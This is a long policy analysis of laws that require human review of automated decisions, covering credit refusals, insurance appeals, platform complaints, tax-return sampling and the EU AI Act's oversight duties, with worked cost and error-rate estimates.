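An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, the bureau said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

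The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain itself. The bureau went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still gave CK no more information, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the bureau had already done enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a firm has to disclose.

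The right to an explanation that the Court of Justice recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is mainly meant to help people contest a decision. The firm must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough, because most people could not follow them. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender might tell the car buyer that it would have approved her loan if she had missed one payment instead of two.

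The Vienna court also asked whether CK had to be able to check that the bureau's explanation was true. Its appointed expert thought the bureau should disclose the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal. It ruled that if a firm believes an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was involved.

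The judgment helps most with the third step, understanding the refusal. But the explanation under Article 15 also depends on a request, so an applicant may have to write once to learn the reason and again to contest it. She may also sensibly give up if a good explanation shows that the lender used her correct income and that it is far too low. Better explanations might therefore leave the request rate about the same but raise the reversal rate, because fewer people with hopeless cases would ask.

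An accurate explanation can also fail to reveal a mistake. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay, describes work by three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular methods of explaining a model cannot show whether its decision was wrong. An applicant who is told that €300 more income would have changed the result learns that it depended on her income. To check whether the model used the correct figure, she needs to see her data, which Article 15 also lets her request.

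### What the Berlin and Hamburg fines punished

German regulators in Hamburg and Berlin have fined financial companies over automatic credit card refusals. The Hamburg case was about a failure to explain the refusals, but the Berlin case involved more than that, though lawyers and journalists usually describe both the same way.

The customer in the Berlin case doubted the automatic refusal because he had a regular high income and a good SCHUFA score. When he asked for the reasons, the bank gave him only general statements about its scoring. The Berlin data protection authority's annual report, BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2023*, explains that he could not meaningfully contest the decision without reasons specific to his case. In setting the fine of €300,000, the authority took into account that the bank had a high turnover and had deliberately designed its application and disclosure process this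 way, but it reduced the amount because the bank admitted the breach and had begun to change its procedures.

Two of the three breaches the authority listed concern information: the general duty of transparency in Article 5 and the right to an explanation in Article 15. The third concerns the safeguards in Article 22(3), in conjunction with the contract exception in Article 22(2)(a), so the bank was also penalized for leaving the customer unable to use a safeguard. The authority did not list a breach of the prohibition in Article 22(1). By citing the contract exception, it apparently accepted that the bank could let software decide, and it did not fault the bank for having nobody look at the application first.

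HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a press release from the Hamburg data protection authority, reports a fine of €492,000 against another financial company. Its software had rejected several customers' card applications despite their good credit. When they asked why, the company did not adequately fulfil its duties to inform them. The press release cites no GDPR articles. It mentions that the law allows automated decisions only under narrow conditions, but it describes the company's failure as one of inadequate answers. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) interprets the fine the same way. The Hamburg company also cooperated and accepted the penalty.

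In both cases the breach came to light because customers asked a question and got a bad answer. To avoid such a fine, a lender needs staff or software that can answer applicants properly, even if no loan officer reads applications before they are refused. The customers also had good credit, so they had reason to suspect a mistake, whereas someone with two missed payments might have accepted the same bad letter.

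### Whether asking seems worth the trouble

The last two steps, expecting a change and making the effort, depend on each other. An applicant has reason to ask for review if her estimated chance of success, multiplied by what a different decision would be worth to her, outweighs the time and annoyance of asking. If a car loan is worth €1,000 to her and asking takes an hour that she values at €30, any chance above 3% is enough. If paying for headphones in instalments is worth €10 to her, asking isn't worth the hour even if she is certain to succeed.

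A refused applicant may be able to get a loan from another lender, which makes a successful review worth less. A new application may take five minutes, so some people with strong cases will apply elsewhere instead of asking for a review. Applicants whom every lender refuses, perhaps because of the same error in a credit bureau's file, have the most to gain from a review, but they may also be the most discouraged.

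Lenders can influence each factor in an applicant's decision to ask for human review. Filling in a form with one text box takes less effort than sending a letter with copies of her payslips, and a refusal that reads as final makes her think a request is less likely to succeed. She usually has to guess her chances, since lenders have no duty to tell her how many earlier requests succeeded.

### Appeals against American health insurers

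The marketplace figures cover insurance plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, a website run by the US government. In 2024 the insurers denied about 85 million claims for treatment by doctors and hospitals in their networks, 19% of the total. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials to the insurer, which is about 0.3%, or one in 320. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the decisions that people appealed, so they changed about a third. (The counts it prints give 63% upheld.)

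This low rate overstates people's reluctance to appeal. The insurers count claims, which patients or their doctors submit after treatment, and one illness can produce a dozen of them. A quarter of the reasons for denial were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. The figures also leave out denials that the insurer reversed after someone resubmitted the claim correctly. In the 2023 survey, which counted people rather than claims, one in ten of those who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. The survey is probably the better comparison for refused loans, because a refusal is usually a single event that the applicant remembers.

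Ignorance of the right explains only part of the gap. In the same survey, 34% of people with marketplace plans knew that they could appeal to someone outside the insurer. If all current appeals came from this group, and everyone else appealed just as often once they learned of the right, the rate would triple to about 0.9% of denied claims.

People appeal far more often when they still need the treatment. Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, and they require advance approval for many expensive treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024. Patients or those acting for them appealed 11.5% of these, up from 7.5% in 2019, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. The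 doctor who ordered the treatment may help a patient with the paperwork, while a refused borrower has nobody comparable, except perhaps a car dealer who wants the sale.

| Setting | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | About 0.3% | About 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
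| Traditional Medicare, approval before treatment, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The rates also vary greatly under the same rules. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, the share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS Health. The share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Differences in patients and treatments must explain some of this, but the twelvefold difference in appeal rates suggests that what a firm denies and how it handles denials matter a great deal.

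These figures don't distinguish denials by software from denials by people, so they measure how often people contest decisions in general. Insurance customers also have a contract that entitles them to certain treatments, while loan applicants have no entitlement to a loan, so a bank's reviewer can more easily refuse again. Both the request rate and the reversal rate could be lower in lending.

The example lender automatically refuses 30,000 people a year once it closes its review band. A request rate of 0.3% would mean about 90 reviews a year, and 11.5% would mean 3,450, which is still less than a quarter of the 15,000 standing reviews the band produced.

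### Complaints to online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, contains a rule closer to Article 22. Article 20 of the DSA lets users complain to a platform that has deleted their post or suspended their account. The platform may use software to delete a post, but Article 20(6) bans it from deciding the complaint solely by automated means. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question to the Commission, refers to this ban.

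A user therefore needs to know less than a refused borrower. Any complaint about the decision brings in a person, so she does not have to find out that software made the first decision or ask specifically for human review. This removes most of the first two steps, although she still has to know that she can complain.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the Act's first two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. At one minute per appeal, reviewing them all would take about 2.75 million hours, the full-time work of more than 800 people for two years. Review on request can create a lot of human work when a firm makes enough decisions and complaining is easy.

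These figures leave out decisions that nobody appealed, so they do not give a request rate. They also do not transfer easily to lending. A complaint about a deleted post may take only a few taps. Restoring the post costs the platform almost nothing, while a bank that reverses a loan refusal puts several thousand euros at risk, so the platform has less reason to defend its original decision.

KPMG compared audits of platforms and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties. It named complaint handling under Article 20 as one of the worst areas. The Commission has also made preliminary findings about how platforms let users report content and appeal. The law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) advises companies to simplify the steps for users because they risk fines of up to 6% of global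 revenue.

The reversal rate also depends on which requests count as appeals. *Report Appeals*, published by Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, covers EU appeals about decisions on earlier reports of content. Of 161 appeals in the first half of 2025, Tumblr approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid. A lender could get a similar result by treating most requests for review as incomplete.

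Few people seek outside review after a firm rejects their appeal. In the American marketplace plans, customers took about 4% of rejected appeals to an outside reviewer. For the EU's platforms, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) mentions more than 1,800 cases before independent dispute bodies, compared with roughly 115 million complaints that the platforms had rejected.

### What reversals reveal about people who do not ask

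When insurers reverse four out of five denials that people appeal, the share of all denials that are wrong could still be higher or lower, because the people who appeal may differ from those who do not.

Let *q* be the request rate and *v* the reversal rate. Suppose for the moment that reviewers are always right. The wrong decisions they find then make up a share $qv$ of all adverse decisions. Among the remaining $1-q$, which nobody reviewed, the share of wrong decisions could be anything from none to all. The overall error rate *e* therefore lies between these limits:

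$$qv \le e \le qv + (1-q)$$

In Medicare Advantage, people asked for review of 11.5% of denials (*q*), and 80.7% of those reviews reversed the denial (*v*), so between 9.3% and 97.8% of all denials were wrong. For marketplace plans, the range is from 0.1% to 99.8%. When few people ask for review, the range stays wide even if the reversal rate is high.

The next table shows three ways a lender could arrive at the same published figures. In each, the lender refuses 1,000 people, 30 of them ask for a review, and 24 of those 30 succeed.

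| Who asks | Wrong refusals among the 30 who ask | Wrong refusals among the 970 who do not | Error rate among those who do not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people who can tell that their refusal is wrong | 24 | 10 | 1% |
| A random selection | 24 | 776 | 80% |
| Mostly people with time and confidence, who are less often refused wrongly | 24 | 873 | 90% |

The first row is more plausible than the second, because people usually have some idea of whether they can repay a loan. The customers in Berlin and Hamburg asked because they had good credit. Data from traditional Medicare also provide some support. Patients appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. We would expect this difference if only people with strong cases appealed about equipment. But Kaiser had the fewest appeals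 and the lowest success rate among the Medicare Advantage insurers, so a low request rate does not always mean strong cases.

The third row cannot be ruled out either. If Binns is right that contesting a decision takes time, confidence and knowledge, some people with good cases will not ask for review because they lack these. The self-employed plumber with irregular income may be both harder for the software to assess and too busy to write to the bank.

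Reviewers can be wrong, and KFF cautions that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document. Likewise, a lender may have been right to refuse a loan on the information it had before the applicant sent a payslip. Reversing that refusal does not show that the software made a mistake, but it suggests that other refused applicants might have got loans if someone had asked them for payslips.

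A lender can estimate how many unchallenged refusals are wrong by having loan officers review a random sample of them. If they reviewed 300 and found 15 that the lender should have approved, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. At 20 minutes per case, this would take 100 hours, and a right to review on request does not require the lender to do it.

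## Laws that require human review without a request

Some laws require a person to review cases even if no one asks. These laws have to specify which cases, because a general duty of human oversight lets each firm decide how many to review. Existing rules select cases by outcome or at random, and a European rule on face recognition also sets how many people must check each result.

### Suspending a platform worker

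The European Union's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers companies such as Uber that organise people's work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision that harms the worker as much.

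Article 10(5) sets a minimum requirement for human involvement. A platform that suspends 500 people in a month must have people make all 500 decisions, even if nobody complains. It cannot avoid this by relying on a contract or the worker's consent, and the rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees. The Digital Omnibus would widen the GDPR's contract exception, but that would not weaken the requirement, because Article 10(5) does not depend on the exception.

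The directive also gives workers the right to request a review. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. Self-employed workers who count as business users under another EU law do not have this right, but a person must still make the decision to suspend them.

Article 10(5) leaves open which decisions are harmful enough to fall under it. The directive's definition of automated decision-making includes the allocation of work and the price of individual assignments, but Article 10(5) mentions neither. A platform could therefore leave a driver's account open and have its software stop offering her rides. A court might well treat that as equivalent to a suspension, but a driver whose offers fell by a third would have a harder case. Any rule that depends on a decision's outcome gives firms a reason to reach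 a similar result in a way the rule does not name.

It is also unclear how much the human has to do. On a literal reading, an employee who clicks "suspend" 200 times a day has taken 200 decisions. Article 10(2) requires enough staff to oversee the systems, with the training and authority to override them, and protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so. That protection would have helped the Polish caseworkers who feared punishment for correcting a profile. But Article 10(2) covers the people who oversee and evaluate the software's effects, and they may not be the ones who decide on suspensions. Courts will probably use the test that the Amsterdam judges applied to Uber's risk team, under which a symbolic act does not count.

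Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Delay is the most serious objection to this rule. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that her driver is drunk, software could block him within a second. Article 10(5) contains no exception for short or urgent suspensions, so the platform needs someone on duty all night. This burdens a small company, though a large one can share a night shift across many countries. Cost is a weaker objection, because platforms suspend few people compared with the number of rides they arrange. Deciding 500 suspensions at 20 minutes each takes 167 hours, about a month's work for one full-time employee.

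### Denials of treatment in California

California adopted a similar rule for health insurers in 2024. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use software to examine requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

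The Californian rule is more precise than the Platform Work Directive's "human being", since it specifies both who decides and what that person has to look at, but it doesn't specify how long the review must take. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so reviews that short would violate the Californian rule, but a regulator has to obtain the insurer's records to detect them.

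The rule also applies only to decisions about medical necessity, which made up 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denying claims in the federal marketplace figures. California runs its own marketplace and is not in those figures, but if its insurers are similar, software alone can still make most denials, for example because a claim is a duplicate or the plan excludes the service. An insurer has some influence over whether it describes a treatment as unnecessary or as excluded.

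Software may still approve a request immediately, so only patients whose requests it would have denied have to wait for a physician's review. State law limits that wait to five business days in ordinary cases and 72 hours in urgent ones.

A lender under such a rule could let software approve loans, but a loan officer would have to decide every refusal. If examining a likely refusal costs €15, a lender that cares only about its own costs will prefer to approve an applicant automatically when it expects to lose less than €15 on the loan. This would benefit some borderline applicants, but the Consumer Credit Directive limits the effect because it bars lenders from granting a loan after a negative assessment.

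Legislators can also require human review based on what is at stake in a decision, whatever its outcome. Green's survey of 41 policies includes a Canadian rule that requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Because the rule also covers approvals, it removes the incentive to approve borderline cases automatically, but it costs far more than reviewing only refusals where most decisions are favourable.

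### A random sample of tax returns

German tax offices can issue an assessment automatically if their software finds no signs of risk in the return, but since 2017 section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code has required officials to examine a random sample of returns comprehensively. Officials must also check whatever the software flags, and they can pick further cases themselves. A taxpayer can bring in an official by writing in a free-text field on the return, because section 155(4) treats such an entry as a reason for a person to handle the case.

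Bundesrechnungshof (2016), Germany's federal audit office, supported the reform but asked parliament to make several terms more precise, including the list of requirements that contains the random sample. The tax administration still decided the size of the sample. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, a state audit office, reported in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) that the state's tax administration had cut its sample quota from 3% to 2%, the level in the other states, from the 2018 tax year. The state's tax offices issue more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so the cut removed at least 13,000 comprehensive examinations annually without any change in the law.

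The auditors then re-examined how officials had handled 488 randomly selected assessments and found defects in 293 of them, or 60%. In some, officials had misapplied tax law, and in others they had not established the facts. Officials had made inquiries in only one case in five. They had skipped checks as simple as the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace, even when the claim looked doubtful. The auditors saw no difference in thoroughness between the random sample and ordinary cases, in which officials check only the points the software has flagged.

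The cases came from a few tax offices, so the 60% figure may not hold for the whole state. The tax administration also replied that officials had handled most of the cases before it introduced special training. But auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar problems. Because of the legal duty, officials put their names to the required number of cases, but they examined them much less than the Code demands.

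The defects also made the random sample less useful for its other purpose, revealing errors that the risk filter misses. The federal and state working groups that adjust the filter rely mostly on these cases. If an official approves a sampled return without checking it properly, the statistics count it as a case in which the filter correctly found nothing. The auditors concluded that nationwide decisions about the software might rest on unreliable data.

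The auditors proposed that a senior official sign off the sampled cases. The tax administration declined because this did not fit a national sign-off scheme then being prepared. Bavaria's finance ministry considered special quality teams but rejected them because there was no evidence from other states that they helped. According to ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up by the Bavarian state auditors, such evidence could hardly exist, because only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams. The ministry relied on training instead, and the auditors eventually accepted that it had largely met their concerns.

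### Whether the sample has slowed automation

Tax offices call an assessment that no official has handled an "Autofall". *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), a government answer to members of parliament, gives the national share of income tax assessments that were Autofälle in each of three years. *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025), a similar answer from Berlin's government, goes back to the year before the rule took effect. *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg, 2025) provides the figures for Baden-Württemberg.

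| Year | Germany | Berlin | Baden-Württemberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 4.4% | – |
| 2018 | – | 11.0% | – |
| 2020 | – | 14.8% | – |
| 2022 | 12.9% | 20.2% | 12.6% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
| 2024 | 16.7% | 25.3% | 15.9% |

The automated share in Berlin rose every year and was almost six times as high in 2024 as in 2016. The sample may still have slowed the rise, because the same reform expressly permitted fully automatic assessments, which pushed the share up. Berlin's government does not measure how individual laws affect the share.

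Arithmetic gives a better answer. Let *a* be the share of returns in which the software finds nothing to check, and *s* the share that it selects at random from all returns. The automated share is then

$$A = a\,(1-s)$$

With *A* at 16.7% and *s* at 2%, *a* is about 17.0%, so the national rate would have been roughly a third of a percentage point higher without the random sample. A 2% sample is a real obstacle only when software could handle nearly everything, and even then it allows a rate of 98%.

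If officials find errors in the sample, the working groups might also respond by flagging more returns. They could equally find that a type of return is safe to automate. Either way, most of the human work in German tax offices comes from the points that the software flags, and the administration decides what the software flags, much like a lender that sets its own review band.

The number of cases people handle can rise even as the automated share grows. Baden-Württemberg's tax offices completed 4.1 million income tax cases in 2022 and 4.7 million in 2024. If the published automation rate applies to all of them, officials handled about 9% more cases in 2024, up from 3.6 to 3.9 million. Staff numbers in tax offices nationwide fell by less than 1% over the same period.

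The choice between requiring review of a percentage of refusals and requiring a minimum number would matter a great deal for a lender. Suppose that 5% of a lender's refusals are wrong and that loan officers review a random 2% of them. A lender with 30,000 refusals would review 600 and could estimate its error rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. A lender with 1,000 refusals would review 20, and its estimate could be off by almost ten points. Precision depends on the number of cases reviewed and hardly at all on their share of the total. Legislators should therefore require a minimum number if they want to measure errors, though a percentage makes more sense if they want people to keep deciding cases.

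Reviewing a sample reduces the share of automated decisions only if it happens before the decisions are issued, as when officials examine sampled tax returns before sending the assessments. A lender could examine its sample after refusing the applicants. That would not delay anyone and would measure errors just as well, but software would still have made every decision.

### Two people for one face

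Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only rule discussed here that sets a minimum number of reviewers. It applies to remote biometric identification, in which software compares people, often in a crowd, with a database of faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

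A second reviewer helps most if her mistakes are independent of the first one's. Let *f* be the probability that a reviewer confirms a false match, and ρ the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. Both confirm it with probability

$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$$

In the London trial of live facial recognition, officers stopped 14 people whom the software had wrongly identified and rejected 16 other matches. If those 16 were all false, the officers confirmed 14 of 30 false matches, so *f* was about 47%. An independent second check would have cut the 14 wrongful stops to six or seven. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two checks, about ten would have remained. The result may well be closer to ten if both officers look at the same blurred picture and tend to trust the software.

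The Act requires separate verification but does not explicitly bar the second person from knowing what the first concluded. Recital 73 allows both to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. To avoid unnecessary burdens and delays, automatic logs of the two verifications can be enough. Such logs can show that two people clicked at different times, but not that they examined the system's result.

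Requiring a second reviewer means that more correct matches are missed, even when both reviewers are careful. If each recognises 90% of correct matches, together they confirm only 81%. That loss is acceptable when a false match can lead to an arrest and a missed one means that someone walks past a camera unidentified, but it is more serious when the person missed is an abducted child.

The largest gap in the requirement is that EU or national lawmakers can set it aside for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two reviewers disproportionate. Authorities have the most reason to use such systems in these fields, so the rule could protect people mainly where they face the least risk.

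### The AI Act's general oversight duties

Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI outright because they pose an unacceptable risk to EU values. The Act permits high-risk systems on conditions that include human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

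The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act does not require anyone to use these abilities on a given share of cases, so a firm can comply by having trained staff watch a dashboard while software decides every application.

Article 14 does not seem to require a person to examine every result. Article 14(4) does refer to the ability to disregard the output "in any particular situation", and an overseer can hardly do that if the software sends out refusals within seconds. But she can reverse a refusal afterwards, and the Act requires these abilities only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. Article 14(5) is stronger evidence against such a requirement, because it imposes the check by two people "in addition" to the ordinary measures. If those measures already required a person to examine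 every result, the legislators would have needed to ask only for a second person.

Another weakness is that the duty to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias falls on providers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the bias also has causes within the organisation that uses the system, where the provider has little influence. For example, a software company can display a warning, but the bank decides how much time a loan officer has for each decision. The article also argues that the duty will probably be hard to enforce, because proving that someone deferred too much to the system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

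### Credit scoring and the delay to December 2027

Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score are high-risk under Annex III of the Act, apart from those that detect financial fraud. A lender that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is usually also the provider. If simple statistical scorecards do not count as AI, many lenders will have no duties under the Act.

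Where it applies, the lender has to name competent people to oversee the system, tell applicants that the system is high-risk and explain to people who ask what role it played in a decision. Before using the system, the lender must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, describe how human oversight will work and notify the supervisory authority of the result. The notifications could at least show authorities which lenders have people reading applications. But a lender may truthfully report that nobody reads them, and Article 14 alone would give the authority little ground to object.

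These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that a separate part of the Digital Omnibus delayed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The same changes weakened a general duty to train staff, so firms must now take measures to support employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The separate requirement that overseers be competent remains.

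Until December 2027, European lenders therefore have no oversight duties under the AI Act for their scoring models. Some may have none afterwards either, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. This exemption will matter less over time because lenders rebuild their models every few years, but changing the cut-off score would probably not count as a change in design.

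### What each rule would require of a lender

The lender with 100,000 applications and 30,000 likely refusals a year shows how far apart these rules are. A review costs €15, as before.

| Rule | Applications that people must examine | Yearly cost | Highest automated decision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every refusal | 30,000 | €450,000 | 70% |
| Two people confirm every refusal | 30,000, twice each | €900,000 | 70% |
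| People examine a random 2% of all applications | 2,000 | €30,000 | 98% |
| A person must be able to step in | None | An overseer's salary | 100% |

The cost of having a person review every refusal depends mostly on how common refusals are. Platforms can easily afford this rule because they suspend few workers, but this lender turns down three applicants in ten. Legislators could exempt small loans, which earn too little to cover the cost of review, although people who borrow small amounts may be the least able to contest a refusal.

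Reviewing a random sample of refusals costs little but directly helps few applicants. If 5% of refusals are wrong, this lender wrongly turns down 1,500 people each year, and a 2% sample would include about 30 of them. The others benefit only if the lender uses what it learns to correct its software. Such spot checks also would not satisfy Article 22.

Nominal sign-off can undermine any rule that requires people to act, because it takes less work than real review and looks the same in the statistics. Green proposes requiring evidence that oversight works before an institution may rely on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A legislator could write such a standard into law, but someone would then have to measure the improvement.

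The German audits show that outsiders can check whether officials were thorough by repeating their work. The officials had not been, even though the Code required a comprehensive examination. A financial supervisor could enforce a rule on refusals in the same way. If it re-examined 300 of the lender's 30,000 reviewed refusals and found that loan officers had missed a paid debt or misread a payslip in many of them, the lender would find it hard to claim that anyone had read the rest.
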